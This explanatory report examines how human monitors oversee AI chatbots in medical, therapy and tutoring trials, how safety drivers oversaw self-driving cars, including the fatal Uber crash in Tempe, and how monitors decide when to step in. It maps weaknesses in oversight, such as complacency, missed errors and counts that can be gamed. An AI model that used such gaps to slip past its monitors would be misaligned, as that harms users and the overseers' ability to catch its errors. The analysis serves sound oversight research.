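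The doctor responsible for a conversation saw four buttons beside each of Mo's messages and had to press one within the 15-minute limit. Three rated the message and the fourth hid it, and the patient could see when the doctor had hidden a message. In the Boston trial, a monitor who saw nothing wrong did nothing, so the record doesn't show whether the doctor was paying attention. The click required of Alan's doctors doesn't prove that they read the message carefully, but it records a judgement that somebody can check later.

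After each conversation, the same doctor reread it and rated Mo's questions, advice and accuracy, and the conversation as a whole. The doctor also had to check in with the patient, so every conversation ended with some human intervention, even when Mo had made no mistake.

| Level of review | Result |
|---|---|
| 1,265 messages | 45 rated poor, 3 hidden |
| 298 completed conversations, accuracy | about 95% with no inaccuracy, 1 with potentially dangerous inaccuracies |
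| 298 completed conversations, overall | about 95% good or excellent, none dangerous |

The doctors flagged one conversation for potentially dangerous inaccuracies but called no conversation dangerous overall. They rated the two separately, so the overall rating alone could miss a dangerous statement in an otherwise acceptable conversation. Lizée and colleagues report that the three hidden messages caused no harm, and they take the few necessary interventions as confirmation that Mo still needed a doctor's oversight.

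The accuracy rating also picked up problems that hardly appear in the count of hidden messages. If 95% of the 298 conversations were free of inaccuracies, about 15 contained at least one, five times the number of hidden messages. Most of these errors were presumably too small to justify hiding a message and taking over the conversation. However, the doctor who had passed a message also reviewed the conversation, and would probably repeat any medical misjudgment made the first time.

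Alan's doctors rated the accuracy of Mo's chats but not their colleagues', so the trial doesn't show whether 5% is better or worse than a doctor would do alone. The trial used the control group only to compare patients' experience, and among the fifth of patients who answered, satisfaction was slightly higher with Mo (4.58 out of 5, compared with 4.42). The conversation ratings also leave out the 42 people who started with Mo and dropped out. Some probably lost interest, but any who left because the advice seemed wrong would be missing too. Lizée and colleagues also warn that three weeks may be too short to reveal rare but serious failures.

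### Therabot

Both medical trials dealt with a single complaint in a single conversation. A therapy chatbot talks to the same person for weeks, and its users may be at risk regardless of what it writes. The Therabot trial, published in March 2025 by Heinz, Mackin and colleagues as *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, gave the chatbot to 106 people. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct something inappropriate Therabot had written.

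Brodeur and colleagues report that staff monitored all of Therabot's responses and contacted users after an inappropriate response or when there was an immediate safety concern, which means the review took place after responses were sent. They mention a 15-minute limit for Mo but give none for Therabot. The delay matters because people can open a therapy app at any hour, whereas AMIE's patients came to a scheduled call with a doctor already on the line. A trial could truthfully say that a human monitored every message even if staff didn't read a 3 a.m. message about suicide until later that morning.

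The 13 corrections were for errors by Therabot. The 15 safety interventions were not necessarily for errors, because a user who mentions suicide may need a call from a human even if the chatbot has replied perfectly. A trial that adds the two counts together therefore makes the chatbot look worse than it was. The monitor of a therapy chatbot has to watch the user as well as the software. AMIE's monitors also had to watch both, since danger to the patient and severe distress were grounds for a stop, but neither occurred in the Boston trial.

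Brodeur and colleagues cite Mo and Therabot as trials that, like their own, needed few safety interventions. Whether Therabot needed few depends on whether they are counted per user or per message. There were 28 interventions for 106 users, or roughly one for every four people, though some people may have needed more than one. The rate per message would be far lower, because users exchanged messages with the chatbot over weeks. A hospital deciding how many staff it needs would find the rate per user more useful, because it plans around the number of patients.

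### LearnLM in five schools

The tutoring trial ran for seven weeks in May and June 2025 on Eedi, an online maths platform, with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15. When a pupil in the tutoring group got the first question of a unit wrong, one of 17 tutors opened a chat. The platform then randomly assigned the tutor to write alone or to supervise LearnLM, so the same tutors did both jobs, sometimes within one lesson.

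For each chat, the platform gave LearnLM the question, the pupil's wrong answer, the misunderstanding that this answer usually reflects and an explanation of the correct solution. This left little room for factual error. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* cautions that the results offer limited evidence about subjects such as history or literature, where questions have no single right answer.

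The pupils also knew less about the arrangement than the patients in Boston did. They had heard before the trial that tutors might use AI, but their screen looked the same in both kinds of chat, and LearnLM was instructed to present itself as a human tutor. Because a tutor approved every message, the pupils were in effect talking to both a human and an AI. This arrangement makes it unlikely that they behaved differently because an AI was involved, but it also gave them no particular reason to watch for an AI's mistakes.

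Gemini 2.5 Pro made a first attempt at sorting the tutors' 926 changes by purpose, and researchers and two tutors then checked the result.

| Main purpose of the change | Share of the 926 changes |
|---|---|
| Pace of the conversation | 44.3% |
| Factual or contextual clarity | 33.6% |
| Tone or persona | 19.5% |

Most changes of pace let a pupil move on. LearnLM tended to ask pupils who had found the right answer to explain why it was right, and all five tutors who gave interviews described pupils losing patience with this. One tutor recalled that pupils "just got frustrated" and then lost interest in the question. To adjust the tone, tutors removed emojis or greeted a pupil they had helped before, whom LearnLM could not recognise. A third of the changes, affecting more than 300 drafts, made a message clearer or fitted it better to the exercise, though very few of those drafts were wrong.

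Tutors found nothing harmful in the changed drafts. Five contained errors. One had the wrong highest common factor for 6 and 9, and another contained a stray word in Chinese characters. The other three misstated a detail of the exercise or the pupil's answer, for instance by mentioning three numbers where there were two.

The size of an edit is a poor guide to its importance. In the highest common factor example, the tutor corrected a mathematical error by changing one digit, from 2 to 3. That correction counts towards the trial's headline figure, the 76.4% of drafts that tutors approved with no changes or with changes to only one or two characters. Nearly all of these tiny edits removed or swapped an emoji. A tutor who rewrote a whole sentence to spare a bored pupil another question made a much larger edit, but the draft was already mathematically sound.

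Pupils did about as well with supervised LearnLM as with a tutor alone. They were more likely to answer the first question of the next unit correctly (66.2%, compared with 60.7%), but the plausible range for this difference runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. LearnLM never wrote to pupils unsupervised in the trial, so these results are for the tutor and the model together.

Over the seven weeks, the tutors' average comfort with AI tools rose from 3.4 to 3.9 out of 5, and three of the five interviewed said they had picked up new ways of teaching from LearnLM's drafts. One came to be disappointed whenever a chat arrived without AI suggestions. These changes suggest the tool was useful, but they could also make a monitor slower to disagree with the model. A trial could test for that by comparing how often tutors edited drafts in the first week and the last.

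### How the four trials compare

| | AMIE | Mo | Therabot | LearnLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the monitor saw a message | At the same time as the patient | Within 15 minutes of sending | After sending | Before sending |
| What the monitor could do | Interrupt or end the chat, correct errors afterwards | Hide a message, stop Mo, take over, contact the patient | Contact the user, correct the chatbot | Approve, edit or replace each draft |
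| Amount monitored | 100 completed chats | 1,265 messages, 298 completed chats | 106 users | 3,617 drafts |
| Interventions | 0 stops, 3 remarks (up to 6 chats in later coverage) | 3 hidden messages, plus a doctor's message after every chat | 15 for safety, 13 corrections | 926 changed drafts |
| Later check | Eight doctors, some of them monitors, rated the transcripts | The same doctor reviewed the whole chat | None known | Tutors reviewed the changed drafts |

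The number of interventions ranged from 3 to 926 across the trials, largely because intervening took much more effort in some than in others. A tutor could delete an emoji in a second without the pupil knowing. A doctor in Boston had to interrupt a patient's conversation, and a doctor at Alan who hid a message had to take over the chat. People put up with small flaws when fixing them is awkward, so a trial whose monitors have only drastic powers will record few interventions even if the monitors notice many problems. Alan partly solved this with a "poor" button, which let doctors flag a bad message without taking over. They used it 15 times as often as the button that hid a message.

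The trials look more alike when only substantive errors are compared. LearnLM's five known errors come to 0.14% of its drafts, while Alan's doctors hid 0.24% of Mo's messages. Per conversation, Alan's doctors found some inaccuracy in about 5% of chats, and AMIE's monitors corrected or added something in 3% to 6%. This close agreement doesn't show much, because the definitions differ and a misdated operation is hardly comparable with dangerous advice. Still, both medical trials suggest that a doctor who reads along will find something to correct in roughly one chat in twenty, and the next trial could plan for a similar rate.

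Medical trials have also used approval before sending. In an earlier study with simulated patients, the AMIE team let the chatbot collect the medical history but not give medical advice. It sent its proposed diagnoses and treatment plan only to a supervising doctor. According to Brodeur and colleagues, AMIE did better at this preparatory work than nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care doctors. The doctor doesn't need to follow the chat live, because the riskiest part of the output can't reach the patient without approval, but patients don't get an immediate answer. Another company, Hippocratic AI, limits the danger by giving its chatbots only low-risk tasks that involve no diagnosis and having them hand patients over to nurses.

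Screening probably did as much as monitoring to keep the number of serious interventions low. AMIE's trial turned away emergencies, pregnancies and mental health complaints. Mo passed on two in five conversations, including those with signs of mental distress. LearnLM already had the answers to the questions it worked on. Of the four, only Therabot took on people who were there because of their mental health, and only its staff recorded a substantial number of interventions over users' safety.

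Screening of this kind is sensible in a first trial, but it keeps monitors from seeing the cases where they would be most needed. Two people with excluded problems still reached AMIE. None of the Boston patients had to go to an emergency department, and the doctors watching AMIE never saw it try to send a real patient there, though its developers had trained it to do so when necessary.

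## What happened when safety drivers watched self-driving cars?

Google began testing self-driving cars on public roads in 2009 with safety drivers at the wheel, so driving has one of the longest records of live monitoring with stopping authority. The record includes a death that an attentive monitor could probably have prevented and about a decade of official figures on how often monitors intervened. Two companies have since removed their monitors.

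### The safety driver's job

Few monitors have had more complete authority than Uber's safety drivers, who could switch off the driving system at once by touching the brake, accelerator or steering wheel, or by pushing down a red knob on the centre console. Uber required them to watch both the road and the system, with their hands hovering above the wheel and a foot above the brake. They also noted unusual events on a tablet. Their training took at least three weeks and included a closed course where motorised dummies stood in for pedestrians.

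Safety drivers go through long stretches in which nothing happens, but have very little time to act when something does. DEKRA, a German vehicle inspection company, describes a study of 770 takeovers and 124 accidents in which the great majority of takeovers on real roads apparently came without warning from the car. Most experiments on takeovers test people who do get a warning. The time people needed to take over ranged from 2.8 to about 40 seconds, depending on the task, the warning and the definition of a safe takeover.

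### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was a modified Volvo with one safety driver, and it had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Investigators could compare the system's data with video of the driver.

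| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | No detection yet | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman and classes her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Laser sensor switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classes her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classes her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
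| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off as the driver takes over | Turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

The system never classed the woman as a pedestrian, and it wasn't designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept predicting that she was standing still or travelling along the next lane when she was walking towards the car's lane.

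Uber had limited the system's braking because it feared the car would brake violently for hazards that weren't there. When only hard braking could prevent a crash, the system waited one second while it checked the hazard, or until the driver took over. It did not tell the driver it was waiting. After that second, it braked hard only if it could still avoid the crash without exceeding a set limit of about 0.7 g, although the car could manage about 0.9 g on that road. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gently. In Tempe the alert came a fifth of a second before the impact, too late for anyone to react.

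The car had Volvo's own emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars and brake commands might have conflicted. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path with its braking on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

That left the safety driver to watch the road, but her phone was streaming a television show. She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look, one lap earlier on the same stretch of road, lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car at 45 mph to travel a third of a mile.

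A driver watching the road with a foot above the brake might have been able to prevent the crash, with little time to spare. The car left a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact, and from then on the woman would have been where drivers normally look. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see her and begin to respond. Full braking within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve would have stopped the car in time.

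### How Uber supervised its monitors

The NTSB gave the probable cause of the crash as the driver's failure to monitor the road and the system. It also listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor supervision of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes. Prosecutors later charged the driver.

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one ready to take over and the other noting events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, because a new tablet made note-taking easier and the change let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) reports that Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, used two people per car. The second person in an Uber car was mainly there to take notes, but could also have spotted hazards and would have discouraged the driver from watching television. Removing that person also gave the driver a reason to look away from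 the road, because the driver now used the tablet.

Uber filmed its safety drivers with a camera in each car, but supervisors rarely watched the video, and usually only after someone had reported a possible breach. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these occasional checks caught 18 drivers breaking the phone policy. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of the Tempe driver before the crash. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before it, so a short clip from that trip would have revealed the problem. It is unknown whether she had behaved the same way on earlier trips.

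Her employment record also showed no sign of trouble. She had completed the route 73 times with the system driving and had never received a reprimand. She had earned a performance award for the last quarter of 2017, but it was for professionalism, collaboration and initiative, which don't show whether someone is watching the road.

The Board attributed her distraction to automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that seldom fails. Drawing on laboratory research, it concluded that "humans are very poor at this task" and get worse at it as the automation improves. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and each uneventful trip gave the driver more reason to expect the next one to be uneventful.

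When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people back in each car, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and stopped holding back its own system's brakes. A new camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds and sent the video to a supervisor. Uber limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two, and let any employee request a halt to testing over a safety concern. It also reduced testing to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. These measures were meant to make an ordinary person's lapses in attention short, visible or harmless, rather than to rely on unusually vigilant people.

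### California's disengagement reports

For most of the past decade, the main public record of what safety drivers did came from California, where companies testing self-driving cars had to report each year how often the cars left autonomous mode. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) later used these figures to study the technology's limits. California calls these events disengagements. The September 2024 text of the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* counts them only when a failure of the technology is detected or when safe operation requires the test driver to take control immediately, so taking over to stop for lunch is not reportable.

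Google's first report covered September 2014 to November 2015. According to Automotive Fleet, the cars detected 272 of their own failures and told the driver to take over, while drivers decided to take over for safety 69 times. Only those 69 interventions depended on a person noticing a problem. Google replayed them in simulation and concluded that the car would have hit something in 13 of them if the driver had not taken over.

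Google's cars drove about 424,000 miles in autonomous mode in that period, a decade ago, so a driver prevented a collision roughly once every 33,000 miles. At an average of 25 mph, that is about one every 1,300 hours, or eight months of full-time work.

The other 56 takeovers may also have been justified. A car can drift out of its lane or misread a traffic light without hitting anything, and a safety driver should not wait to see whether it will crash. The published count of 69 takeovers combined prevented crashes with precautions.

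Consumer Watchdog's *What We Can Learn About Autonomous Progress From California Disengagement Reports* gives reasons why companies' disengagement rates cannot be compared. Some companies do more of their testing in simulation or in other states. Engineers may disengage the system on purpose to check it. The definition of a disengagement leaves room for judgement, so one company may report an event that another leaves out. A car on a quiet suburban street also meets fewer difficulties per mile than one in central San Francisco.

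A low disengagement rate isn't a sign of safety either. Suppose two companies use identical software that would crash ten times in 100,000 miles if no one intervened. The first tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy. They do so 100 times and prevent all ten crashes. The second tells its drivers to wait until a crash looks certain. They take over eight times and prevent eight crashes, but miss the other two. The second company can report less than a tenth as many disengagements, even though it had two crashes and the first had none. A company could therefore lower its rate by making its drivers less cautious.

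A disengagement report combines caught errors and false alarms into one total and leaves out missed errors, so one has to look at crashes to find them.

### Tesla's monitors in Austin

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a safety monitor aboard, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). At first the monitor usually sat in the front passenger seat, away from the steering wheel and pedals. Riders' videos showed monitors stopping the car with a button on the touchscreen. Tesla later moved monitors to the driver's seat for highway trips, and Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that monitors were behind the wheel in two of the crashes described below.

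A monitor in the passenger seat can stop the car but cannot steer it, and stopping is sometimes the wrong response, for instance when a truck is close behind. California's motor vehicle department (California DMV, 2026) issued draft rules in January 2026 that define a test driver as someone in the driver's seat, which would exclude a monitor in the passenger seat.

If a Tesla got stuck, the monitor in the car could also ask for help from a teleoperator, an employee who drives the car remotely. Some trips therefore had two human overseers.

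#### Seventeen crashes with a monitor aboard

Companies must report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Tesla withheld all its crash descriptions as confidential business information for almost a year, then released them all in May 2026. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* covers July 2025 to March 2026, and all 17 cars had a monitor aboard. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) sorts the same reports by who or what made contact.

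| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another road user hit the Tesla | 8 |
| The Tesla hit something while driving itself | 7 |
| The Tesla hit something under a teleoperator's control | 2 |

The Tesla was standing still in six of the eight crashes caused by others, so a monitor could have done little about those six. In the seven crashes where the system made contact, the cars hit a metal chain, a trailer hitch, an electrical pole, a parked tow truck, two kerbs (one after a puncture) and a dog that ran into the road. Apart from the crashes involving the dog and the puncture, these look like errors that a monitor was there to catch. None of the descriptions includes an attempt by the monitor to stop the car.

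That doesn't mean the monitors were inattentive. Most of these contacts happened at walking pace, and a few more inches of clearance would have avoided them. A monitor in the passenger seat would find it hard to judge the left-hand mirror, which is what struck the tow truck. The reports also list the monitors' failures but omit the crashes they prevented, which is the opposite of the gap in California's disengagement figures. Without both, nobody outside Tesla can work out what share of dangerous errors its monitors caught.

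The two teleoperator crashes began with a request for help. In July 2025 a car would not move forward, so its monitor called for support, and the teleoperator drove it over a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026 another teleoperator drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph. In July, Electrek (2026) reported a third remote-driving crash, in Houston, and noted that Tesla does not disclose how often teleoperators step in. In a similar case before Tempe, an Uber safety driver swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. Human takeover therefore does not guarantee safety, because the person can also make mistakes and may be taking over abruptly or through a camera.

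#### Taking the monitors out

Tesla began removing monitors on 22 January 2026, according to Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of the company. The removal was gradual, and monitors were still aboard in the two crashes reported for March. By late August, the whole Austin fleet appeared to be running without them, according to Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*. In September, Tesla put dozens of its Cybercabs on the city's streets. ABC News' *Musk launches steering-wheel-free taxi service* (2026) reports that these have no steering wheel or brake pedal, so a safety driver could not steer or brake in the usual way. Cybercabs had been in eight crashes by 19 November, according to Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*.

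Motorhead counts 43 robotaxi crashes up to September 2026, 19 with a monitor and 24 without. The driverless cars had covered nearly 2 million miles by then, or about 83,000 miles per crash. For the period with monitors, Fortune (2026) gives about 700,000 paid miles, by which point Tesla had reported 14 crashes, or one per 50,000 miles. On these figures, the cars seem to have crashed less often once the monitors were gone.

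The comparison is too weak to support that conclusion. Paid miles exclude driving without a passenger, but at least nine of the 17 crashes in the released reports happened with no passenger aboard. The cars with monitors therefore drove farther than the paid miles show, and their crash rate was lower. The software and the service area may also have changed between the two periods, and a company has good reason to remove monitors first where its cars perform best. Driverless crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September. Without monthly mileage, it is hard to tell how much of that rise came from more cars on the road.

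Crash counts also miss errors that don't cause a crash. In October 2026, NHTSA opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The review covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles, and opening it does not mean that NHTSA has found a defect. The supporting evidence included three links to video footage. A monitor in the car could have noted every such case, so removing monitors also removes this information, along with the protection they provide.

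### Waymo before and after its safety drivers

Waymo, as Google's self-driving project has been called since 2016, extended the method of replaying takeovers in simulation before it relied on driverless cars. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, by Schwall and colleagues at Waymo (2020), covers 6.1 million miles in and around Phoenix, nearly all with a safety driver. The cars had 18 actual collisions or minor contacts. For each takeover, the team also simulated what would have happened if the driver had not stepped in, and found another 29 contacts.

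Without safety drivers, there would have been about 47 contacts instead of 18, so the drivers prevented roughly 62% of those 47. That percentage is close to a measurement of sensitivity, which none of the chatbot trials produced. It probably understates how alert the drivers were, because in some of the 18 contacts another vehicle hit the Waymo and no safety driver could have helped. It also depends on the simulator correctly predicting how the car and everyone around it would have moved over the next few seconds.

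About 65,000 of those miles, or 1%, had nobody at the wheel. Waymo could therefore compare a small driverless operation with a large monitored one in the same area before expanding. After the expansion, it could count actual events instead of using simulations to estimate the effect of having no driver. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2025) compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human drivers' records in the same cities. They found about 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury and 92% fewer that injured a pedestrian.

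The later evidence is stronger because it measures actual injuries, with no monitor intervening to mask the system's errors. But Waymo could collect it only by exposing the public to unmonitored cars. The earlier simulations gave Waymo some reason to expect that the risk would be acceptable, which a raw count of disengagements would not have done.

Waymo's cars can still ask remote staff for advice. But according to Motorhead, Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company, have filed more than 2,700 crash reports since 2021, and none describes a person driving the car remotely when it crashed. Tesla has filed five reports of crashes that happened while a person was driving remotely, three of them since it began removing monitors.

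### From the road to the conversation

Serious errors are rare in chatbots too. Each Boston doctor watched about fourteen AMIE conversations over several months, too few to make boredom likely. A full-time monitor reading dozens of chats a day would be much more like the Tempe driver on her 74th lap. Trials with a few motivated doctors may therefore overstate how well monitoring would work as a routine job.

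The problem of trust also applies to chatbots. If monitors relax as failures become rarer, an update that improves a chatbot also makes its monitors less likely to notice the remaining errors. The team would have to retest both the monitors and the software after the update. Uber's remedies would be easy to adapt, with shorter shifts, a second reader for some conversations and regular checks on what the monitor was doing. The click that Alan required for each of Mo's messages is one such check.

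Doctors monitoring a chat have more time to react than safety drivers do. A safety driver who looks away for five seconds may miss the whole event, but a doctor who does the same can scroll up. The doctor can usually also take time to reread a worrying message or ask a colleague. Emergencies leave less time, but still more than the two to four seconds available in Tempe.

Errors on the road, however, are much easier to recognise than errors in a chat. Anyone who had looked up in time would have known that the car had to avoid a woman with a bicycle. In a chat, the error may be a question the chatbot never asked. Crashes are also apparent immediately, unlike much of the harm from bad advice.

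Waymo's best method would also be hard to copy. Engineers replaying a takeover need to predict a few seconds of movement, but replaying a conversation that a monitor interrupted would require predicting what the patient would have typed next and whether they would have followed the advice. Bean and colleagues found that simulated users poorly predicted how real people fared with a chatbot, so such replays would need testing against real conversations before anyone relied on them.

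## How does a monitor decide to step in?

A monitor has to notice that something may be wrong, judge how likely it is to cause harm, weigh stopping against waiting, and act in time to help. The safety driver in Tempe failed at the first step, as does a doctor who doesn't notice that the chatbot skipped a question it should have asked.

Even an expert can find it hard to judge how likely harm is. If a chatbot tells a patient with a headache to rest, the advice is good for most headaches but dangerous for a few, and the monitor may have only the patient's typed words to judge by.

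Waiting is often reasonable. The Boston doctors spoke to each patient as soon as the chat with AMIE ended, so they could leave a wrong date of surgery uncorrected for a few minutes at little risk. A possible emergency needed a faster response. Waiting also gives the chatbot a chance to correct itself, though the patient may leave the chat before it does.

Whether the monitor can act in time depends partly on how the system works. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies the ways people lose control of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by, for example, running code or sending messages. An agent working in the background may hand back control only after it has done something consequential, and sometimes it continues after the user has tried to stop it.

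### When a stop is worth its cost

A false stop, where nothing was wrong, interrupts a patient who was getting good advice and may frighten them. A miss lets harm happen. Call the two costs C_false and C_miss, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. If the monitor puts the chance of harm at *q*, stopping costs (1 − *q*) × C_false on average and waiting costs *q* × C_miss. Stopping is therefore the better choice when

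*q* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Suppose a miss is 50 times as bad as a false stop. The monitor should then step in when the probability of harm exceeds 1/51, or about 2%, which means stopping even a conversation that is 97% likely to be harmless. Most stops under this rule will turn out to have been unnecessary. A hospital that reprimanded doctors for every unnecessary stop would train them to stop too late.

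The 50 is only an illustration. Somebody has to choose the real figure, and if the protocol doesn't, each monitor will choose one privately.

### Telling harmful chats from harmless ones

Monitors judge from an impression of how badly a conversation is going, not from a probability on the screen. Signal detection theory describes how to turn such an impression into a decision. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) explains the theory with a commuter who looks at the sky each morning and decides whether to cycle or drive. The sky tends to look worse on days when it will rain, but some dry days start out looking just as bad, so however carefully the commuter looks, they will sometimes cycle in the rain and sometimes drive on a dry day.

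A monitor's level of worry works like the look of the sky. Harmful conversations cause more worry on average than harmless ones, but the two ranges overlap. The theory separates two things that a simple count of stops mixes together:

- Discrimination, written *d′* ("d-prime"), is how well the monitor can tell the two kinds of conversation apart. It is the distance between the average worry in harmful and in harmless conversations, measured in standard deviations.
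- The threshold is the level of worry at which the monitor stops the conversation.

With a *d′* of 2 and a threshold halfway between the averages, a monitor would catch 84% of harmful conversations and wrongly stop 16% of harmless ones. A lower threshold catches more harm but causes more false stops, and a higher one does the reverse. Only a higher *d′* can improve both. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the same theory to people who have to detect inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

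The best threshold depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a given level of worry arises in harmful conversations than in harmless ones. Multiplying the odds of harm before the conversation by this ratio gives the odds after seeing the evidence. Combined with the cost rule above, this means the monitor should stop when

likelihood ratio > (odds against harm) × C_false / C_miss

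If 1 in 200 conversations is harmful, the odds against harm are 199 to 1. With a miss 50 times as bad as a false stop, the evidence has to be 199/50, or about 4, times as common in harmful conversations. At 1 in 1,000, it has to be about 20 times as common. If worry follows a bell curve of the same width in both kinds of conversation and *d′* is 2, these thresholds lie 1.69 and 2.50 standard deviations above the average for a harmless chat. Over 10,000 conversations, the best policy gives these results:

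| | 1 in 200 harmful | 1 in 1,000 harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations | 50 | 10 |
| Caught | 31 (62%) | 3 (31%) |
| Missed | 19 | 7 |
| Harmless conversations stopped | 452 (4.5%) | 62 (0.6%) |

### Why an ideal monitor stops less when harm is rare

The monitor in the second column is as attentive and skilled as the one in the first but catches half as large a share of the harm, because the same warning sign indicates a lower chance of harm when harm is rarer. If 1 in 200 conversations is harmful, a remark that is four times as common in harmful conversations as in harmless ones raises the chance of harm from 0.5% to 2%, which is just enough to justify a stop. If 1 in 1,000 is harmful, the same remark raises the chance from 0.1% to only 0.4%, and stopping is not worth the disruption.

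A monitor who ignored this and kept the old threshold would catch six of the ten harmful conversations instead of three, but would also stop 454 harmless ones. If each false stop counts as 1 and each miss as 50, this monitor's errors would total about 643. Letting every conversation run would total 500, so on these figures this monitor would be worse than none. The best policy totals about 408.

When a developer improves a chatbot, even a perfectly rational monitor will let through a larger share of the remaining errors. The kind of complacency that crash investigators found in Tempe would raise that share further. Users are still better off, because the number of missed harms falls from 19 to seven.

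If catching three harms in ten seems too few, the trial's designers can decide that a miss is worse than the 50 to 1 ratio implies, or they can help the monitor tell harmful conversations from harmless ones, perhaps by showing the patient's medical record next to the chat. If *d′* rose from 2 to 3 and 1 in 1,000 conversations were harmful, the best policy would catch 69% of harms and still stop only 0.6% of harmless conversations.

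Real monitors are unlikely to match the ideal. Lynn and colleagues note that in laboratory tasks that reward some correct answers more than others, people do not easily adjust their thresholds to the rewards. Monitors in an early trial also don't know how common harm is, which is one of the things the trial is meant to measure.

### Written criteria and the monitor's own judgement

AMIE's four grounds for stopping a session required very different amounts of judgement from the doctor. If the patient asked to end the session, the doctor had nothing to decide. The third ground, "potential for clinical harm", depended almost entirely on the doctor's judgement. Read literally, it covers nearly every medical conversation, because almost any advice could harm somebody, so the doctors must have applied an unwritten threshold.

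Three equally skilled doctors could apply that criterion very differently. Suppose they all have a *d′* of 2 and all know that 1 conversation in 200 is harmful, but they disagree about how much worse a miss is than a false stop:

| A miss is worse by a factor of | Stops when the chance of harm exceeds | Harmful conversations caught | Harmless conversations stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 31% | 0.6% |
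| 50 | 2% | 62% | 4.5% |
| 250 | 0.4% | 87% | 19% |

One doctor would stop about 19% of all chats and another fewer than 1%, so the total number of stops a trial reports would depend partly on which doctors were on duty. A trial could measure these differences before enrolment by giving all its monitors the same transcripts and comparing where each would have stopped.

Narrow criteria reduce this variation. They let the team settle hard questions in advance, when nobody is under pressure. An auditor can later check whether the monitor followed the criteria, and a monitor who stops a chat and turns out to be wrong is better protected. The Daejeon protocol takes this approach, using graded alerts that trigger a fixed response.

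But a list covers only the dangers its writers thought of. In Boston, both remarks about emergencies concerned something AMIE had left out, so a list of forbidden statements would have missed them. Brodeur and colleagues had good reason to leave the wording open. A stricter version could have kept the open criterion and added a few situations in which the doctor had to stop, and a rough probability threshold for everything else, such as a 1 in 50 chance of serious harm.

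Hospitals have tried combining a list of criteria with discretion. In the MERIT trial, which Hillman and colleagues published in 2005, a group of Australian hospitals introduced emergency teams for patients who were getting worse. Ward staff were supposed to call the team if a patient showed any of several measurable signs, such as a very fast pulse, or if they were seriously worried for some other reason. Even so, they called it for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went into intensive care. Some staff may have missed the signs, and others may have seen them and held back.

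### Small signs and small fixes

A conversation can go wrong gradually, but the theory so far treats it as a single piece of evidence. Suppose a chatbot passes over a worrying symptom and later reassures the patient too quickly, and that each lapse is twice as common in harmful conversations as in harmless ones. Neither lapse alone reaches the likelihood ratio of 4 needed for a stop at a base rate of 1 in 200. If the lapses are independent, their ratios multiply to 4, which is just enough. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a stop would take five such lapses.

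A monitor who judges each message separately would let all of them pass. Alan's doctors had to rate Mo's messages one by one, which may encourage this habit, although the doctors also reviewed the whole conversation at the end. A running note of minor concerns would help, as long as the monitor remembers that lapses are rarely independent. A chatbot that has misunderstood a patient may repeat the misunderstanding in every message, and the fifth repetition adds little new evidence.

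The calculation also includes only two choices, to stop or to do nothing, but monitors usually have milder options. If an unneeded remark is a fifth as bad as an unneeded stop, and a remark prevents the same harm, a miss becomes 250 times as bad as a false alarm. The monitor should then speak up at a 0.4% chance of harm, as in the last row of the table above. This may partly explain why the Boston doctors made three remarks and no stops.

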